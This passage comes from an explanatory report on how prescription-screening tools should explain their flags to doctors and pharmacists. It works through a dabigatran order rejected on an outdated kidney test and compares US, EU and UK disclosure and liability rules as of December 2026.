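The pharmacist looks for a newer blood test, finds the result of 85 and types it into the box. The clearance becomes 39 mL/min and the kidney rule no longer applies. The screen should then show the results of the other checks, such as duplication and interactions.

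Showing a confidence level would add little here, because the tool has applied a fixed rule to a number. For a classifier, the first line would have to read "resembles orders that pharmacists changed", and a reliability figure might be worth the space. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues accompanied better decisions, but other models produced it. The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions cites a study in which showing the tool's own certainty helped overall, but clinicians did worse when that certainty was high.

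### What the prescriber and the pharmacist see first

The doctor should see the flag while the order is still open. The flag should show the fact that triggered it and, directly below, the doctor's options: repeat the creatinine, choose another anticoagulant, or keep the order and give a reason.

The pharmacist needs the decisive fact first and then the doctor's response to it. The pharmacist can check the record to verify a note such as "Doctor kept the order: creatinine 85 after recovery", with the date of the test. "Doctor accepted the risk" gives a busy pharmacist nothing to verify and might persuade them to approve the order without checking. In a long queue, the pharmacist would also use the severity level to decide whose prescription to open first. This arrangement is a judgement based on each person's job, because none of the timing experiments compared prescribers with pharmacists.

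An explanation doesn't help if the flag goes to the wrong person or arrives too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medicines that interrupted doctors who opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert, for nurses, relied on old entries in the patient's problem list and offered no action. Better wording would not have fixed either alert.

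### Override reasons and a stored copy

The reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert can reveal a fault in the tool, but only if the choices are specific. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", gave little insight. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often saying that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. This suggests that many wanted a fresh value before changing a drug. Getting a fresh value first is also the right response to the woman's old creatinine result. Clinicians also left 98 free-text comments, some of which explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended medicine or that the doctor considered the decision a colleague's.

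For the dabigatran flag, a short list of reasons could lead directly to repairs:

| Reason for the override | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| A newer result exists (value and date) | Find out why it did not reach the tool |
| The patient's age or weight is wrong | Correct the record |
| The limit does not apply to this patient | Check the rule against the label |
| The doctor has weighed the risk and kept the drug | Review the decision and the patient's outcome |
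| Other (free text) | Look for a reason that belongs on the list |

An optional text box is probably enough for minor flags. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that single hospitals have shown that requiring a justification for overriding severe alerts is feasible. That is weaker evidence than showing that the requirement prevents harm.

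The tool should also store the verdict, the values with their dates, and the explanation as the clinician saw them, along with the rule or model version and the clinician's response, with its reason and time. Running the tool again later is no substitute, because SHAP can rank a different input first on a second run, a language model can write different reasons, and the patient's record will have changed.

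Suppose the pharmacist accepts the rejection, the woman goes without an anticoagulant, and she has a stroke a month later. By then the laboratory link works, and an investigator who opens her record sees a creatinine of 85 that everyone appears to have ignored. The stored copy would show that the tool had only the older result of 130, and whether the date of that result was on the screen. If 30 of the last 40 overrides of the same flag also mentioned a newer result, the hospital had enough information to find the broken link before she was harmed.

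## What do the law and professional bodies require the tool to disclose?

As of December 2026, the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly covers information about a screening tool as a whole. None gives pharmacists a general right to the reason for a single verdict. American device law comes closest, because suppliers can avoid device regulation if clinicians can check the basis of each recommendation.

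### The American test for staying outside device regulation

Software that helps clinicians to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device in the US, which brings it under FDA. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of that definition. Two law firms' guides, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), set out the four conditions that the software must meet:

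1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

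A tool that compares the dabigatran order with a creatinine result should easily meet the first two conditions. The fourth matters most for explanations, but it is a condition for an exemption rather than a duty to explain. A supplier may sell a tool whose basis nobody can review, but FDA can then regulate it as a device and may want evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, many suppliers can choose between explanation and testing, the two safeguards that researchers argue about.

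Suppliers judge for themselves whether they qualify and don't need FDA's approval first. The condition is also met if the software is meant to let a pharmacist review the basis for its recommendations, even if a busy pharmacist doesn't do so. In the Australian experiment, most of the medical students who saw false alerts followed them although they could have checked.

### What FDA recommends showing

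The statute does not define "basis". FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An analysis in the National Law Review also lists relevant information about the patient and other "knowns and unknowns" among the items to disclose. The table applies these items to an invented American tool.

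| What FDA recommends showing | Possible wording for the dabigatran flag |
|---|---|
| Intended use and population | "Checks anticoagulant orders for adults, for use by doctors and pharmacists" |
| Required inputs | "Age, sex, weight, creatinine, reason for treatment, other medicines" |
| How the developers built and validated it | "Applies the dose limits in the FDA label. Pharmacists reviewed 1,000 orders to test it" |
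| This patient's information, and what is unknown | "Clearance 25 mL/min, from a creatinine of 130 µmol/L measured three weeks ago. No newer result received" |

Only the last row changes from patient to patient, and that row would lead the pharmacist to the newer blood test. The 2022 version of the guidance listed missing, corrupted and unexpected input values as examples of what to show.

A rule-based tool can meet these recommendations fairly easily. A classifier's supplier could list the inputs and describe the training, but the pharmacist might still not know why a particular combination of inputs produced a high score. An outlier detector has a weak claim to the exemption if its supplier won't reveal which patients it uses for comparison, since it flags prescriptions based on that comparison.

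### What the January 2026 revision changed

FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, so FDA applies the same test to a written rule and a trained model. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, and much of the legal commentary is about the 6 January version.

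Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third condition. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. With the old creatinine result, the American label would allow the woman 75 mg of dabigatran twice daily, but her doctor could also choose another anticoagulant or repeat the test. The new policy might therefore not cover a screen that shows only "change to 75 mg". The screen would not need the policy if it listed all three options.

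The National Law Review reports that FDA also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third condition. The agency now considers urgency and the level of automation when it assesses whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The same screen could therefore pass when a pharmacist is checking a routine order and has time to open the record, but fail when an emergency doctor is treating a major bleed and may not.

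### The American model card and its removal

A second set of American rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's payment rules make it hard to do without. Surveys cited in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) found that 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024.

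Since January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known limits, and its training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. ONC called the set of attributes a model card. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

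The duty had two limits. First, it covered only predictive tools. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which requires an algorithm or model to derive relationships from training data. The Strasbourg classifier would fit this definition, but a fixed kidney rule would not. Second, the duty applied only to tools supplied as part of the certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. The record system's developer did not have to describe a screening tool that a hospital bought separately, even if the tool's flags appeared in the record system.

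The list for rules written by experts was shorter and included a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release and revision dates. For the dabigatran flag, the citation could have shown the pharmacist whether the kidney limit came from a drug label. But neither list included a description of individual verdicts.

ONC has now abolished both lists through a rule known as HTI-5, which it proposed in December 2025 and published in final form on 28 October 2026. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The same rule ends developers' duty under the programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Certified software must still enable decision support that uses medication and allergy data, and must let users of evidence-based rules give feedback.

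#### The dispute over who read it

ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

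Most commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* summarises its letter). Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

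ONC's evidence that few clinicians opened the cards doesn't show how useful a tool's test results are to a purchasing committee, which needs them only once. The low use is plausible, since clinicians in the chemotherapy study skipped even explanations of the case in front of them.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosure requirements. The nondiscrimination rule still requires health care providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as age, sex or race, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Cockcroft-Gault formula uses both age and sex, so a hospital should be able to say why its dabigatran check uses them. The rule does not require the hospital to explain the woman's result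 to anyone.

### When European device law covers a screening tool

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, the Court of Justice of the EU considered software that compared patients' data with the drugs a doctor was thinking of prescribing. The Court held that a function much like prescription screening, which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, is a medical device even though it never touches the body.

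The Court was interpreting an older directive, which the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has replaced. Under the Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. The manufacturer's instructions must state the device's intended purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance and its remaining risks, but they do not have to explain individual results.

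The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment, so a trained classifier that screens prescriptions would normally qualify. A tool that only carries out rules written by people probably would not, because the Act's recitals exclude such systems from the definition of AI. The rule-based dabigatran check would then come under device law alone.

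### Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 of the AI Act

Under the Act, the supplier is the "provider" and the hospital or pharmacy that uses the tool is the "deployer". Three of the four articles place duties on the provider or the deployer, and the fourth, Article 86, gives a right to the person affected.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For a classifier that flags the dabigatran order |
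|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions on accuracy, limits, inputs and known risks | The hospital learns how often flags are right and that the score uses creatinine |
| 14 | Provider, and the deployer for some measures | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output | The pharmacist can overrule the flag |
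| 26 | Deployer | Competent and trained overseers, suitable input data where the deployer controls them, monitoring and stored logs | The hospital trains its pharmacists and repairs the missing laboratory link |
| 86 | Deployer | A clear and meaningful explanation, on request, to a person whom certain decisions affect | Normally nothing |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a reason for each individual verdict. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This could mean that the tool must be built to explain individual verdicts whenever that is technically possible, or only that the instructions must describe an explanation feature if the tool has one. The second reading fits the words better, because they concern what the instructions contain. But a hospital could argue that a score without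 reasons fails the article's first paragraph, which requires the system to be transparent enough for its output to be interpreted.

Article 26 would apply to the old blood test if the hospital's own systems failed to pass on results from one laboratory. The hospital controls that input, so it has to make sure the data suit the tool's purpose. An explanation would help a pharmacist notice the gap, but the hospital would be responsible for closing it.

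Article 86, the "right to explanation", would probably not help the woman. It covers decisions based on the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for health services and tools that triage emergency patients. A screening tool is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. The right also belongs to the affected person, so even where it applies, a pharmacist could not use it to demand an explanation from a supplier.

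European data protection law may also help the patient. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. A pharmacist's review would normally mean that this rule did not cover the woman's case. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if somebody else draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a pharmacy whose staff cancelled every prescription that the tool rejected.

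#### Which date applies

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date therefore applies to a screening tool that is a medical device.

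A tool that is already on the market by then may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act generally applies to such systems only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate transitional rule. A hospital that buys a classifier in 2027 therefore can't assume that the supplier will have to provide the Article 13 information a year later.

How much of the Act will apply to medical devices is also less certain than when it will apply. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists the medical device regulations in Section A of Annex I, so all the high-risk duties apply directly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these regulations to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section, and lawmakers have to bring its requirements into the products' own legislation instead. If the change is adopted, hospitals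 could no longer cite Articles 13, 14 and 26 as duties. Hospitals should check the current text of Annex I before they rely on those articles, and put the information they need into the contract in any case.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002. Under MHRA guidance, decision support software is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning, which can be as simple as a dose calculation. Software that only displays reference information may not count as a device. A tool that calculates the woman's clearance and compares it with a limit would probably be a device in Britain. An American supplier, however, might keep the same tool outside FDA regulation by showing its calculation.

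The 2002 regulations require manufacturers to supply the information people need to use a device safely, taking account of users' training. They do not separately require manufacturers to explain individual outputs. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. These principles encourage manufacturers to communicate how a device reaches its results when that information is available, but they are not binding.

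Reform is under discussion. In September 2025, the MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose remit includes how to distribute legal liability (UK Human Rights Blog, *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2026). Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient (HTN, *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People who answer such a call are not a representative sample. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* summarises the responses as calling for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

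The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. It wants regulation to cover a tool's whole life, because current approaches suit unchanging products that regulators can assess once (HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). New tools would be rolled out in stages and monitored continuously, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers (MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, which took part in the work, reports that the Commission found broad public support for AI, provided there are strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is in use (RCR, 2026).

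Telling a patient that AI took part in a decision discloses much less than telling a pharmacist why the tool rejected an order. The recommendations have not yet changed anything for the dabigatran flag, and the government has said it will respond to them separately.

### Who answers for the decision

Professional rules leave the final decision with the clinician. The General Pharmaceutical Council's *Standards for pharmacy professionals* make pharmacists personally accountable for meeting the standards and require them to be able to justify their decisions. The General Medical Council's prescribing guidance makes doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign. Neither makes an exception for software advice. A British pharmacist who stopped the woman's dabigatran would need a better justification than the tool's output, such as a current clearance below the limit.

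This principle doesn't settle how to divide blame when the tool contributed to the mistake. Marshall (2026), in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*, concludes from the Commission's report that health professionals still need clarity on their responsibilities when they use AI. In an English negligence claim, a court would ask whether the pharmacist had acted as a responsible body of pharmacists would. If the newer creatinine result was in the record and the screen showed the date of the old one, the pharmacist would find it hard to defend not looking for the newer one. If the screen showed only "reject" and the pharmacist could not open the system that held the newer result, more of the blame should fall on the hospital or the supplier.

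American pharmacists are in a similar position. New Hampshire's rule, for example, assigns the review of each prescription to the pharmacist, and state negligence law generally compares a clinician's conduct with what a reasonable colleague would have done. A supplier can strengthen its claim to the FDA exemption by emphasising that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software. The same statement may later help the supplier argue that the clinician was responsible, so hospitals have good reason to check that their pharmacists can actually review the basis of a flag.

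In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Countries had to adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. If an injured patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. So if the woman had a stroke after a wrong rejection, she might learn more in court about why the tool gave its result than her pharmacist could see on the day, but only if somebody had stored the values and the explanation that the tool displayed.

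### What each regime requires for the dabigatran flag

| Regime, December 2026 | Who must provide information, and to whom | What they must provide | Does it include the reason for this verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, software that uses the Cures Act exemption | Supplier to doctor or pharmacist | The means to review the basis of the recommendation | In effect yes, but the items that FDA lists are recommendations |
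| US, certified record systems from 28 December | No duty to provide source attributes | Only what the contract requires | No |
| EU, device law | Manufacturer to the tool's users | Purpose, intended patients, performance, remaining risks | No |
| EU, AI Act, for a trained model from 2 August 2028 | Provider to hospital or pharmacy | Accuracy, limits, inputs, and help with interpreting the output | Arguable |
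| Great Britain, device law | Manufacturer to the tool's users | What they need to use the tool safely | No |

Local rules and contracts can require more than the table lists. The table also leaves out tools that FDA regulates as devices. Suppliers of those tools have to meet FDA's labeling rules and any conditions the agency sets for the specific product.

### Should the law require a reason for each verdict?

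Babic and colleagues would not strictly require explanations, but they would probably accept most of this table if regulators also required good trials of the riskier tools. A duty to explain could even do harm, because a supplier could meet it with a SHAP chart that shows a different main factor on the next run, and a hospital might then assume that legal compliance had solved the problem.

The opposing argument is that professional standards require a pharmacist to justify a decision about one patient, but most of these regimes only require the supplier to describe the tool in general. Amann and colleagues, who regard explanations as a safeguard against errors that remain after validation, would find a general description inadequate. It is also hard to see how a pharmacist can exercise the oversight described in Article 14 if the screen shows only a score.

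A narrower duty would avoid much of this disagreement. The law could require every flag to show the values the tool used, their dates, and the source of any limit it applied. A regulator can check whether a supplier has complied by comparing the screen with the tool's log, which is much simpler than judging whether a chart is faithful. For the woman's prescription, these facts would be enough to expose the mistake, though they would not explain a classifier's score.

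Disclosure to regulators and hospitals also matters. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Those decisions were about payment, not safety, and the figures became public only through a lawsuit. But a hospital could keep the same record for its screening tool without waiting for a law. It could also make it a condition of purchase that the supplier show the date of every blood test.
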